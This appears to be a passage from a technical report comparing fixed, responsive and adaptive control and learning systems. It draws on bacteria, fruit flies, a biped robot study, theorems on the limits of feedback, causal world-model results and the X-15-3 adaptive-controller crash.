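These times are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the process. The 0.4 seconds leaves out settling, the 66 seconds starts after the robot has detected that it is walking badly, and the 30 minutes leaves out the training itself. Only the times for LocoFormer and Waymo run from the change, or its first known harm, to the end of adaptation.

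Still, the differences are large enough that the ordering probably wouldn't change much. The fast systems relied mostly on work done beforehand. LocoFormer's quick recovery, for example, depended on very extensive training. Waymo's engineers had to do the equivalent work after the collisions, because nobody had prepared for that particular truck.

Preparation happens once, while the machine isn't in danger, whereas adaptation happens after every change, often while the machine is performing badly. Two weeks of computing to save half an hour per injury isn't worthwhile for a robot that breaks once, but it is for a thousand robots that break every month. However, preparation helps only with changes that resemble those in the simulation.

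### What each step of delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on whether the error stays bounded. If a becomes 3.8 while the controller with k = 0.5 is active, the error grows 3.3-fold at every step, reaching about 11 times its original size after two steps and 36 times after three.

Delay matters because real steering has limits. With unlimited steering, a system could remove the whole error in one step whenever it learned the right k. Suppose instead that the correction can't exceed 50 and the error started at 1. After two steps, the system needs a correction of about 41, which it can make. After three steps it needs 137, and even the largest possible correction leaves an error of 87. That is larger than the error before the correction, so the system can't recover and crashes.

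If a becomes 1.3 instead, the mismatch is 0.8 and the lasting error stays at or below 5. The car drives equally badly on every step of the delay. In cases like this, good performance later can make up for the time spent learning.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that conditions last for a time T before they change again. A fixed rule loses F per unit of time throughout. A learner loses A per unit of time during a delay τ, and B afterwards. Learning is better if the extra loss during the delay is smaller than the saving afterwards:

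(A − F)·τ < (F − B)·(T − τ)

If A is larger than B, this rearranges to

τ/T < (F − B)/(A − B)

Let F be 0.2, B be 0.05 and A be 1, so that the learner's loss is five times the fixed rule's while it is learning and a quarter of it afterwards. The right-hand side is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. A delay of 30 minutes is worthwhile if conditions last more than about 190 minutes, and a delay of 5 seconds if they last more than about 32 seconds. For the 66-second search for a gait, conditions would have to last more than about seven minutes.

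Variation in T makes little difference. If conditions are equally likely to end at any moment, the 30-minute learner needs them to last about 175 minutes on average instead of 190. The required average is lower because conditions sometimes end before the full delay has passed.

The value of A matters much more. A learner can often keep using the fixed rule until it has something better, as Waymo's cars kept driving on their old software while engineers wrote the new version. A then equals F and the right-hand side becomes 1, so the learner does better overall if it finishes adapting before conditions change again. An invariant system's head start is therefore valuable only if the learner has to perform worse than the invariant system while adapting. That happens when the learner has to try out bad responses, or when it starts from a rule not designed to tolerate the new condition.

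The rule also leaves out the cost of being able to adapt. Sensors, computing and extra parts may cost C per unit of time even when nothing is changing. The condition then becomes

τ/T < (F − B − C)/(A − B)

If C is 0.05, conditions must last 285 minutes for the 30-minute learner to be worthwhile. If C is 0.15 or more, learning is not worthwhile however long conditions last.

### Bacteria that switch and bacteria that keep everything ready

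Bacteria face a simple version of this choice when their food changes. Schmidt, Creutziger and Lenz (2012), in *Influence of Molecular Noise on the Growth of Single Cells*, modelled a population whose supply alternates between two nutrients. One kind of cell makes only the proteins it needs for the present nutrient. It grows quickly but stops for a while after every switch to make new proteins. The other kind always makes the proteins for both nutrients, so it grows more slowly but never stops.

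If each nutrient lasts for T, the lag is L, and the two kinds of cell double every d₁ and d₂ minutes, the switching cells double (T − L)/d₁ times per period and the others T/d₂ times. Switching is better when

L/T < 1 − d₁/d₂

The break-even rule applies here too, with lost growth as the loss. For example, if the doubling times are 60 and 66 minutes and the lag is 30 minutes, switching is better when each nutrient lasts more than five and a half hours.

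A single bacterial species can be invariant towards some changes and responsive towards others. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which *E. coli* that had been short of glucose kept growing without a lag when moved to fructose, mannose, maltose or ribose, but paused when moved to galactose or arabinose. They also found that a population with both invariant and responsive cells wouldn't grow faster than one with only the better kind in the conditions they modelled.

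A lag can also make a deliberately late response worthwhile. Friedman, McCarthy and Rachinskii (2014), in *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment*, modelled cells with two forms, each of which grows faster on one side of a midpoint in the environment. When cells could switch quickly and switching caused no lag, the population grew fastest if they switched at the midpoint. When switching caused a lag and the environment varied slowly and randomly, the population grew fastest if cells waited until the environment was some way past the midpoint. Switching earlier would have made many cells stop growing to prepare for a change that soon reversed. Waiting gave no such advantage when the environment followed a regular wave. Hysteresis, which keeps a controller from switching back and forth, can therefore also increase growth in an unpredictable environment.

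### Sensing or gambling

In a population of bacteria, some cells can switch form at random, so that a few are always ready for conditions that haven't arrived yet. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and a single robot can't do it. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared bet-hedging with sensing. As Friedman and colleagues describe their model, the environment moves among distinct states, sensing it carries a penalty, and cells that don't sense it switch at rates that don't depend on it. Kussell and Leibler found that random switching can outperform sensing when the environment changes rarely.

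A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the right form grows faster than the wrong form by s per hour, that each environment lasts T hours, and that cells switch at random at a rate of h per hour. We can measure losses in the natural logarithm of population size. During each period, cells that leave the right form cost the population about hT. When the environment changes, only about h/s of the cells have the newly favoured form, and the time they need to take over costs about ln(s/h). The total is

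hT + ln(s/h)

which is smallest when h = 1/T. The best switching rate therefore equals the rate at which the environment changes, and the smallest loss is 1 + ln(sT). Cells that sense the environment and respond at once lose cT, where c is the hourly cost of sensing.

With s = 1 and c = 0.05, the loss is 1 from sensing and about 4 from gambling if environments last 20 hours. If they last 200 hours, the loss is 10 from sensing and 6.3 from gambling. The two losses are equal at about 115 hours. Beyond that, gambling has the smaller loss, because the loss from sensing grows in proportion to the duration T, while the loss from gambling grows only with the logarithm of T.

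If the sensing cells also need two hours to respond, they lose another 2 per period, and sensing is the better strategy only when each environment lasts between about 3 and 63 hours. The lower figure is rough because the calculation assumes long periods. In *Regulatory Control and the Costs and Benefits of Biochemical Noise*, Tănase-Nicola and ten Wolde (2008) likewise describe random switching as most efficient when the environment changes either very slowly or faster than the population can respond. They think sensing and responding is the more common strategy for changes in temperature, acidity, food and poisons.

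Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, describe an experiment in which researchers moved 12 lines of bacteria back and forth between still and shaken broth. At each move, they discarded the type of colony that had started the round and began the next round from a single colony of a new type. The surviving type had to be different, but no signal indicated which type it would be. By the ninth round, two of the 12 lines had evolved cells that switched at random between two forms.

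Cells can also combine the two strategies when warnings are unreliable. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models cells that can enter a protected state, which slows their growth but helps them survive stress. If every stress followed a warning but some warnings were false, the best strategy was for only some cells to respond, and for more to respond as the warnings became more reliable. If some stress came without warning, it was best for some cells to protect themselves even without a signal. A single system has to choose one threshold for its alarm and will sometimes be wrong, while a population can spread that risk across its cells, though some of them die as a result.

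### When evolution favours learning

Unlike these bacteria, animals learn in the sense used here, and biologists have asked when learning is better than behaviour fixed from birth. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises David Stephens's 1991 answer that learning is useful when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. If the same food is best in every generation, animals can inherit a preference for it and avoid having to sample. If the best food changes every hour, experience from the morning is useless by the afternoon. Learning is useful between these extremes, when conditions last much longer than it takes to learn about them but not long enough for the best behaviour to evolve.

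Tadeusz Kawecki and Frederic Mery created these conditions for fruit flies, as Kawecki describes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one flavour contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. The researchers then offered both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so an inherited preference for either one was useless.

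At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned reliably, while unselected control populations didn't. With more training, the control flies could reach similar scores, but they took longer to learn and had mostly forgotten after an hour. The selected flies still remembered after three hours. They also did better than the controls at an unrelated task, avoiding a smell that had been paired with violent shaking.

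The flies selected for learning ability lived shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well for food. In other experiments, breeding flies for slower ageing or for tolerance of poor food made them worse at learning. In the break-even rule, these count as drawbacks of being able to learn, which the flies bear even when there is nothing to learn.

In Kawecki and Mery's experiment, experience was always reliable and the best flavour always changed, which is the ideal case for learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separated these two factors in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Suppose that one action is best in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least one half, and that experience indicates the right action with probability r. An inherited preference for that action is right with probability f and a learned preference is right with probability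 r, so learning is better when r exceeds f, provided that learning itself carries no penalty. With r = 0.9, learning is better if f = 0.6 but worse if f = 0.95.

Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), also describes the experiment, which varied both the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best action over 30 generations of fruit flies. The interaction between the two, rather than either one alone, determined whether the flies evolved to learn or not to learn. In a second experiment, over 40 generations, smells were reliable for some populations and colours for others, and each population evolved to learn better about the reliable kind of signal. These results support the theory more directly than comparisons between wild species can, because the researchers controlled the change. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo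 (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that comparisons between species have to assume facts about the evolutionary past that are often impossible to know.

In a 2025 experiment on seed beetles, *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, the benefit of learning depended strongly on whether females had reliable information about where to find good seeds for their eggs.

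Animals must also evolve how long to spend learning. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* gave simulated animals a learning period that reduced their time for finding food. Learning persisted under a wide range of conditions because better choices made up for the lost time. But the delay was worthwhile only once the animals had evolved a good enough way of learning. In simulations that began with random neural networks, the learning period could shrink to almost nothing before that happened, so the researchers fixed it at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations.

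Stephens's requirement that conditions change between generations may be too strict. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled an animal that meets many different situations but can remember responses to only a few. Some of its memory holds inherited responses and the rest holds learned ones. It forgets a learned response if it goes too long without meeting that situation.

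Suppose an animal has 50 places in memory and there are 1,000 situations it could meet. If all 50 places hold inherited responses, it knows what to do 5% of the time. Now suppose it meets only ten of the situations at a time, at random, and this group changes every 1,000 steps on average. With all 50 places free for learning, the animal will have a response in memory more than 98% of the time, though a learned response may be less good than an inherited one. But if the group changes at every step, the figure falls to about 5%, and learning has no advantage. Learning can therefore be useful even if the same 1,000 situations occur in every generation, as long as the animal's immediate surroundings stay the same for long enough.

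### The loss that no learner can avoid

The break-even rule treats the delay as given. In 2014, Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved a limit on how much any learner can reduce its losses when conditions keep changing. Their learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees a noisy reward for that option only. The average reward of each option, μₖ(t), can change over time. The total amount of change over N rounds is

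V = the sum, over rounds t, of the largest change in any option's average reward, |μₖ(t+1) − μₖ(t)|

Dynamic regret is the reward that the learner loses compared with someone who always knows which option is currently best. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi showed that, when V is neither extremely small nor extremely large, every learner's worst-case regret is at least a constant times

(K·V)^(1/3) · N^(2/3)

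They also gave a method that comes close to this limit. It forgets everything at regular intervals and starts learning again.

We can see where the powers come from by choosing the interval, m rounds. Learning from noisy rewards costs about √(K·m) in each interval, and there are N/m intervals, so the total cost of relearning is about N·√(K/m). Information that goes out of date within an interval costs about V·m in total. A short interval wastes reward on relearning, while a long one leaves the learner with old information. The two costs are equal when

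m = K^(1/3) · (N/V)^(2/3)

and each is then (K·V)^(1/3)·N^(2/3). With two options, 10,000 rounds and a total change of 2, the learner should start again about every 370 rounds.

Dividing by N gives an average loss per round proportional to (K·V/N)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, conditions have to change eight times more slowly to halve this loss. If the total change grows in proportion to N, the loss per round never approaches zero. A fixed choice is then better if its average loss is lower than the learner's.

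The bound is for the worst case, in which the change consists of many shifts, each too small for the learner to identify quickly. The same total change in a few large jumps can cause much less loss. This fits the CUSUM calculation, in which a system lost 2σ²·ln γ in detecting a change, whatever the size of the change. A system that had to detect ten small changes would therefore lose ten times as much as one that had to detect a single large change.

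## How wide a range of change can each approach sustain?

The white paper's second claim is true in the running example. One fixed k keeps the error bounded for any a within an interval of width 2. Four stored controllers hold the lasting error to 2 or less for any a from 0 to 4, and a system that estimates a can handle any constant a. But the example has only one unknown number, which affects every step in the same way. A 2026 experiment on a walking robot gave a less clear ranking.

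### Five methods on one robot

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Rui Dai and colleagues compared five ways of controlling TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kg whose legs end in points instead of feet. The changes they tested were a 15 kg load on the robot's torso and a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

Two of the methods were fixed rules trained with domain randomization. The narrow rule was trained with loads up to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, so its training included neither test condition. The wide rule was trained with loads up to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, which covers both. The third method, rapid motor adaptation, was trained on the same wide ranges but also estimated the condition as the robot walked.

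The other two methods used recordings of the robot in the new condition. In parameter identification, a program searched for the load and friction values that made a simulator match the recordings most closely, and engineers trained a new policy with those values. For their own method, Dai and colleagues used the recordings to correct a neural network that predicts the robot's movements, then trained the narrow policy further on that network's predictions.

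The fixed rules are invariant, and rapid motor adaptation is responsive. The two retraining methods are adaptive because data from earlier runs changes the robot's later policy, although engineers organise the learning. The narrow rule may not be purely invariant, though, because Dai and colleagues start from a policy that receives a short history of sensor readings.

The researchers trained all five policies in simulation and tested them in a different simulator for 1,000 seconds, with a new target velocity every ten seconds. The table gives the share of these ten-second segments that the robot completed without failing, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

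| Method | Approach | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | Invariant | 3% (2) | 54% (13) |
| Wide rule | Invariant | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Rapid motor adaptation | Responsive | 70% (26) | 95% (5) |
| Retraining on identified parameters | Adaptive | 96% (6) | 0% (0) |
| Retraining in a learned model | Adaptive | 97% (1) | 99% (1) |

The wide rule scored zero in both conditions even though it had trained on both. It had learned to make the robot walk on its knees, which lowers the centre of mass and keeps the robot stable under very different loads. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the robot was supposed to walk upright, though it might have counted as success if the robot only needed to cross a room. The training reward penalised a low body and any contact with the ground except by the feet, but apparently too weakly to outweigh the risk of falling.

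With rapid motor adaptation, the robot trained on the same ranges and mostly walked upright. This is the experiment's best evidence for the white paper's claim, because the main difference was whether the robot could recognise its condition. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the same method beat a fixed rule by only 11 percentage points, perhaps because one way of walking suited most of those conditions fairly well. The 70% figure is uncertain because the three training runs gave very different results.

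Parameter identification worked for the load but estimated the floor's friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25. The new policy was therefore trained for a floor with good grip and did worse than the narrow rule, whose training had included friction as low as 0.4. A load affects every step, while friction matters mainly when a foot slips, so the recordings may have contained less evidence about friction. The method also adjusts only load and friction, so if the simulator is wrong about anything else, the search may compensate with a wrong value for one of them.

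### How the learned model helped

Dai and colleagues' predictor uses the last 16 sensor readings and commands to predict the next sensor readings, so a change doesn't have to be described by a list of physical quantities. After correcting the predictor with the new recordings, the researchers trained the policy on two-second runs generated by the predictor, without using the robot again. They lowered the reward wherever the predictor was uncertain, to discourage the policy from exploiting the predictor's errors.

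The recordings took about 30 minutes for each condition and came from 20 policies, including some that were only partly trained. This variety mattered because a predictor trained on recordings of one good policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once. In a separate test with a fixed amount of data, the retrained policy scored 0.15 on a normalised scale with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320. The controller in the running example had a similar problem, because it learned little about b while it held the error near zero.

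The imagined runs also had to be short. With 20-second runs, success on the slippery floor fell from 94% to 13%, because each prediction starts from the previous one and the errors accumulate.

Retraining in the learned model improved on rapid motor adaptation mainly when the robot carried the load. Its typical speed error fell from 0.44 to 0.24 m/s, and its power use fell from 134 to 88 watts. On the slippery floor, the speed errors were nearly the same, at 0.28 and 0.27 m/s.

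On the real robot, the narrow rule failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet. With so few trials, a policy that works only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20. Dai and colleagues tested their method on one type of robot, and they didn't run the wide rule, rapid motor adaptation or parameter identification on the real robot. They also didn't compare their method with a long-memory controller such as LocoFormer.

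Each policy was retrained for one condition, and the paper gives no results for the loaded robot's policy after the load is removed. The procedure as a whole can therefore handle a wide range of conditions, with half an hour of recording for each, but each resulting policy could have quite a narrow range.

### A limit that learning can't remove

Even with unlimited computing and a perfect learning method, a system can't handle every change. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys theorems about all possible feedback rules, where a feedback rule is any procedure that computes the next correction from the measurements so far. The theorems therefore cover fixed rules, switching between stored controllers, and every kind of learning while the system runs.

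The central theorem replaces a·y in the running example with a completely unknown function f:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t)

The number L measures the amount of uncertainty. Roughly, the values of f at two points may differ by at most L times the distance between them, plus some constant. L therefore limits how steeply f can rise or fall over long distances, while the constant allows jumps of limited size. For f(y) = a·y, L is the absolute value of a.

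A fixed rule u = −k·y can guarantee a bounded error only if L is below 1. The reason is that f could be L·y or −L·y, and one value of k covers an interval of slopes less than 2 wide. With learning, the limit rises to

3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91

Below this value, a single feedback rule keeps the error bounded for every possible f, but at or above it, every rule fails for some f. This result supports the white paper's claim, since learning nearly triples the uncertainty the system can withstand, but it also sets an upper limit on the benefit.

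The ceiling is consistent with the earlier result that a learner can control any constant a. In that case the learner knows that f is a straight line through zero, so measuring it at one point determines it everywhere. If f could have any shape, a measurement at one point gives little information about distant points.

We can find the threshold from the rule that Guo gives. The system looks up the closest state it has visited before and assumes that f will have the same value now as it had then. If the two states are a distance d apart, this assumption can be wrong by about L·d. The system aims for the middle of the range of states it has visited, which leaves the most room for a mistake in either direction. If that range has width W, the next state lands outside it by at most

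L·d − W/2

This becomes the new d, and W grows by the same amount. Suppose d and W both start at 1. With L = 2, the next three states land 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375 outside the range visited so far, and the fourth falls back inside it. With L = 4, the next three land 3.5, 11.75 and 38.9 outside, and the error grows without bound.

For d and W to keep growing by a factor of g at every step, L has to satisfy

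L = g + g/(2(g − 1))

The smallest such L, over all g above 1, is 3/2 + √2. This calculation leaves out disturbances and the constant in the definition of L, and it covers only one rule, but by the theorem, no other rule has a higher threshold.

### More dimensions and more unknowns

The threshold is much lower for systems with many variables. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proved that an exact threshold exists for any number of dimensions d and is approximately

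1 + (ln d)/(2d)

when d is large. It lies between 1.4 and 2.91 in two dimensions, below 1.141 in 100 dimensions and below 1.020 in 1,000. It never falls to 1, so learning always helps a little, but in 1,000 dimensions the guaranteed improvement over doing nothing is less than 2%. An intuitive reason is that a system with many variables can keep reaching states that are far from everything it has seen.

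Robots can learn to walk despite having dozens of variables because their designers know something about f: mechanics determines most of how a leg moves. The theorem rules out learning arbitrary dynamics from scratch during the run, which is one reason to train in simulation first.

Shared structure helps in networks of machines too. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) studies connected units that all follow the same unknown function f. If every unit can observe the whole network, the threshold is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the connections into any one unit. If each unit has two incoming connections of weight 1, the threshold is about 1.46, regardless of the number of units.

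Knowing the shape of f raises the limit further. Suppose f(y) = θ·y^b for large y, where b is known but θ is not. Ordinary adaptive control works if b is 1 or less. If b is larger, f gets steeper as the error grows, and Guo reports an exact limit of b = 4 when the disturbances follow a bell curve. Least squares keeps the system stable below that limit, but at or above it, every feedback rule has some chance of losing control, with an error that grows faster than exponentially.

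The number 4 comes from a race between learning and growth. A step from an error y(t−1) reveals θ to within about 1/y(t−1)^b, because a larger error makes the disturbance matter less. At the next step, the system multiplies this mistake by y(t)^b, so the new error is about (y(t)/y(t−1))^b. If z is the logarithm of the error, then

z(t+1) = b·(z(t) − z(t−1))

For z to keep growing by a factor of g, b must equal g²/(g − 1). The smallest such b is 4, at g = 2, where the error is squared at every step.

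The limit on the highest power falls when there are several unknown numbers, each multiplying a different power of y. If there are enough of them, no rule can guarantee stability for any highest power above 1. However, *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?* (2018) shows that a system with unknown parameters can sometimes be stabilized even if its growth isn't slow everywhere. The limit therefore depends on the form of the function as well as its fastest growth.

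### How often the system has to measure

A machine keeps moving between measurements, which creates another limit. Suppose it measures its error x every h seconds and holds each correction until the next measurement. The unknown function never exceeds L·|x| plus a constant, so an uncorrected error can grow by a factor of about e^(Lh) between measurements.

Guo reports that some feedback rule works for all such functions if Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, so that a large error can at most quadruple between measurements. No rule works for all of them if Lh is above 7.53. *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Ren and Guo, 2005) lowered the second limit to about 4.757, at which the error could grow 116-fold. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) extended the result to functions that grow faster than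 a straight line, but left the limits for linear growth at log 4 and 4.757.

If L is 2 per second, for example, measuring every 0.6 seconds is enough and measuring every 2.5 seconds isn't. The theorems don't establish whether measuring once a second is enough.

Better knowledge can't always make up for gaps between measurements. Ren and colleagues also describe a result by Xue and Guo for a class of systems with faster than linear growth and continuous random disturbances. No rule that acts only at fixed intervals can stabilize these systems from every starting point, even if the controller knows the function exactly and measures very often.

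### When conditions keep switching

In these theorems, f stays the same while the system learns about it. Guo also gives an exact limit for a case in which conditions change during the run. The error follows

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where A is either A₁ or A₂. The system knows both values but can't observe which one currently applies. After each step, the condition switches with probability p. Some feedback rule keeps the average squared error bounded if, and only if,

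(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) < 1

To see why, suppose that the error is large, so that disturbances can't hide which condition applied at the last step. If that was A₁, the next one will be A₁ with probability 1 − p and A₂ with probability p. The best correction is for the average of the two, weighted by these probabilities. Write Δ for the gap A₂ − A₁. The correction then misses by p·Δ·y if the condition stays the same and by (1 − p)·Δ·y if it switches. The average squared miss is

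(1 − p)·p²·Δ²·y² + p·(1 − p)²·Δ²·y² = p(1 − p)·Δ²·y²

so the squared error shrinks on average only if p(1 − p)·Δ² is below 1. The table compares the largest gap that the best feedback rule can tolerate with the largest for a single fixed k.

| Probability of switching at each step | Largest gap, best feedback rule | Largest gap, one fixed k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
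| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

When p, the probability that the condition changes at each step, is 0.5, the last condition doesn't help predict the next one, so a learner can't do better than a fixed rule. When p is 0.01, the condition lasts about 100 steps on average, and using the latest evidence raises the tolerable gap fivefold. The gap is equally large when p is 0.99, because the condition alternates at almost every step and is just as predictable. Rapid change is therefore harmful only if it is hard to predict.

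A fixed rule can also benefit from regular alternation. If the designers set k to A₁, the rule removes the old error completely whenever A₁ applies, which is nearly every second step when p is close to 1. When p is 0.5 or less, the best fixed k is midway between A₁ and A₂.

Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, notes that feedback can do less when it has to infer the current condition. In this example, a sensor that revealed the condition before each correction would remove the limit, because the system could cancel A·y exactly no matter how large the gap was. A car with a camera that detects each patch of ice in advance could in principle handle a wider range of roads than a car that has to learn about the ice by skidding. The white paper's claim about range groups responsive and adaptive systems together, but a responsive system with a good sensor can have a wider range than any learner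 without one.

### What a system must know to handle many changes

Performing nearly as well as possible across many conditions is a harder goal than keeping the error bounded. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that achieves it under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which quantities influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them from outside.

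Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that a driver who can't see the road has to choose between normal speed and driving slowly. Compared with driving slowly, normal speed gains one point on a dry road and loses three on ice, so it is the better choice as long as the probability of ice is below one quarter. Researchers now tell the driver that they will ice the road deliberately with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. If the natural probability of ice is q, the total probability is

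m + (1 − m)·q

If a driver who always chooses well switches to driving slowly at m = 1/6, q must be 0.1. The researchers then announce that they will also keep the temperature below freezing. If the driver now switches at m = 1/16, the probability of ice in freezing weather must be 0.2. The driver's choices therefore show that cold causes ice, and how often. Richens and Everitt prove that researchers can use similar questions to recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's score, except in rare, finely balanced environments.

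A driver who chooses slightly badly will change speed at slightly the wrong point, which causes a small error in the recovered probabilities. For small losses in performance, this error grows in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well under these changes.

The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment. If driving slowly were best in every condition, the driver would never change speed, and an observer could learn nothing about ice from the driver's choices. An invariant system that performs well because one action is always best doesn't need a causal model.

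A more demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every change in a very large set, including random mixtures of changes to any relevant variable. No real system can handle such a wide range. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with a smaller set would require less complete causal knowledge. They also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

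In both versions, someone tells the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this strengthens their result, because an agent that can cope without the information could ignore it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their own senses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that agents are told about changes and studies agents that observe only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory.

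*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* also calls the term "world model" misleading, because the theorem proves that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate model that it consults. This objection is correct, and it matters to anyone who hopes to find such a model by inspecting a network. It matters less for how wide a range of change the agent can handle, because the agent's behaviour has to reflect the causal facts wherever they are stored.

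In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtained a related result from weaker assumptions. The agent only has to perform well on average over a set of tests, and it may choose at random. In each test, it bets on whether an action will produce a certain result more than k times in n attempts. As k increases, a good agent switches its bet near the expected number of successes, which reveals the probability of the result. With 1,000 attempts and an average loss of 1% compared with perfect betting, Nayebi's bound limits the average error in the recovered probabilities to about 0.07. With a single attempt, an agent can bet well without an accurate model.

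Nayebi also extends the argument to agents that observe only part of their environment. Such an agent must remember enough to tell apart situations that call for different bets, but it needn't distinguish situations that its tests never separate. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot, which walked better using eight learned numbers than using estimates of 17 physical quantities.

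The theorems also suggest that changes of environment are more demanding than changes of task. Richens and Everitt show that an agent that can pursue one goal under every change of environment has enough information to pursue other goals in the same environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that pursuing many goals and handling new environments require different degrees of causal knowledge. A car that can drive to any address in dry weather may therefore lack the causal knowledge to drive to even one of them in snow.

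A system can acquire this knowledge only if its training data contains it. On ordinary drives, a car's wipers are usually running when the road is wet, so a network could learn to brake early whenever the wipers are on. That rule works until a fault leaves the wipers running on a dry day. More recordings of ordinary drives may not correct the rule because, as Richens and Everitt point out, correlations alone generally don't determine which quantity causes which. A simulator that turns the wipers on and off at random, whatever the weather, would provide the missing evidence.

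## How can adaptation make a system less robust?

A fixed rule fails when conditions move outside its range. A system that adjusts itself can also fail well inside its range, because misleading evidence can lead it to change a good rule into a bad one. An adaptive system then keeps the bad rule for its next task.

The best-known case is the crash of the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. It killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

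### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 climbed from ordinary air almost into a vacuum. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none at high altitude, so its controller needed a low gain (the k of the running example) in dense air and a high one in thin air. Two of the three X-15s flew with gains that didn't adjust themselves. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96 controller, which raised its gain until the control loop was about to oscillate. A filter picked out movement at the frequency where oscillation would start. The controller lowered the gain if that movement exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise. The MH-96 therefore needed no air-pressure sensor or table of settings.

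The controller didn't carry its gain from one flight to the next, so it was responsive in the white paper's terms, though control engineers call it adaptive. Learning systems can fail the same way it did.

The X-15-3's adaptive flight control system worked well for most of its career. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 of its flights. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in dense air and better in thin air, where its higher gain removed oscillations before the air thickened on the way down. In a simulator, the system kept the aircraft flyable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot couldn't have flown it unaided. It also compensated for its own broken parts, and pilots noticed only one of the ten electronic faults that occurred over the programme. This helps the flight in progress, but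 it also means that a pilot may not know how little margin is left.

In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe two kinds of signal that could make the controller set the wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all had components at the filter's frequency, so they made the controller lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow commands saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation, so the controller raised the gain past the point of instability. On two earlier flights, this had briefly left the aircraft without roll control.

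Both problems occurred on the last flight. A minute after launch, an experiment in a wing pod began producing electrical noise, which held the gain down. The gain also controlled the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, which came on above 90% of maximum gain and went off below 60%. The rockets were therefore off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. Adams eventually switched to manual rockets, apparently misread a display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

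During the spin, large commands and rapid rotation drove the gain to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but the gain stayed high as the air thickened. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees as fast as their actuators could move them. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

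### Was adaptation to blame?

Thompson and Welsh listed several other causes, including slow actuators and the shared tail surfaces, but wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved". The feature was supposed to work despite such practical limits.

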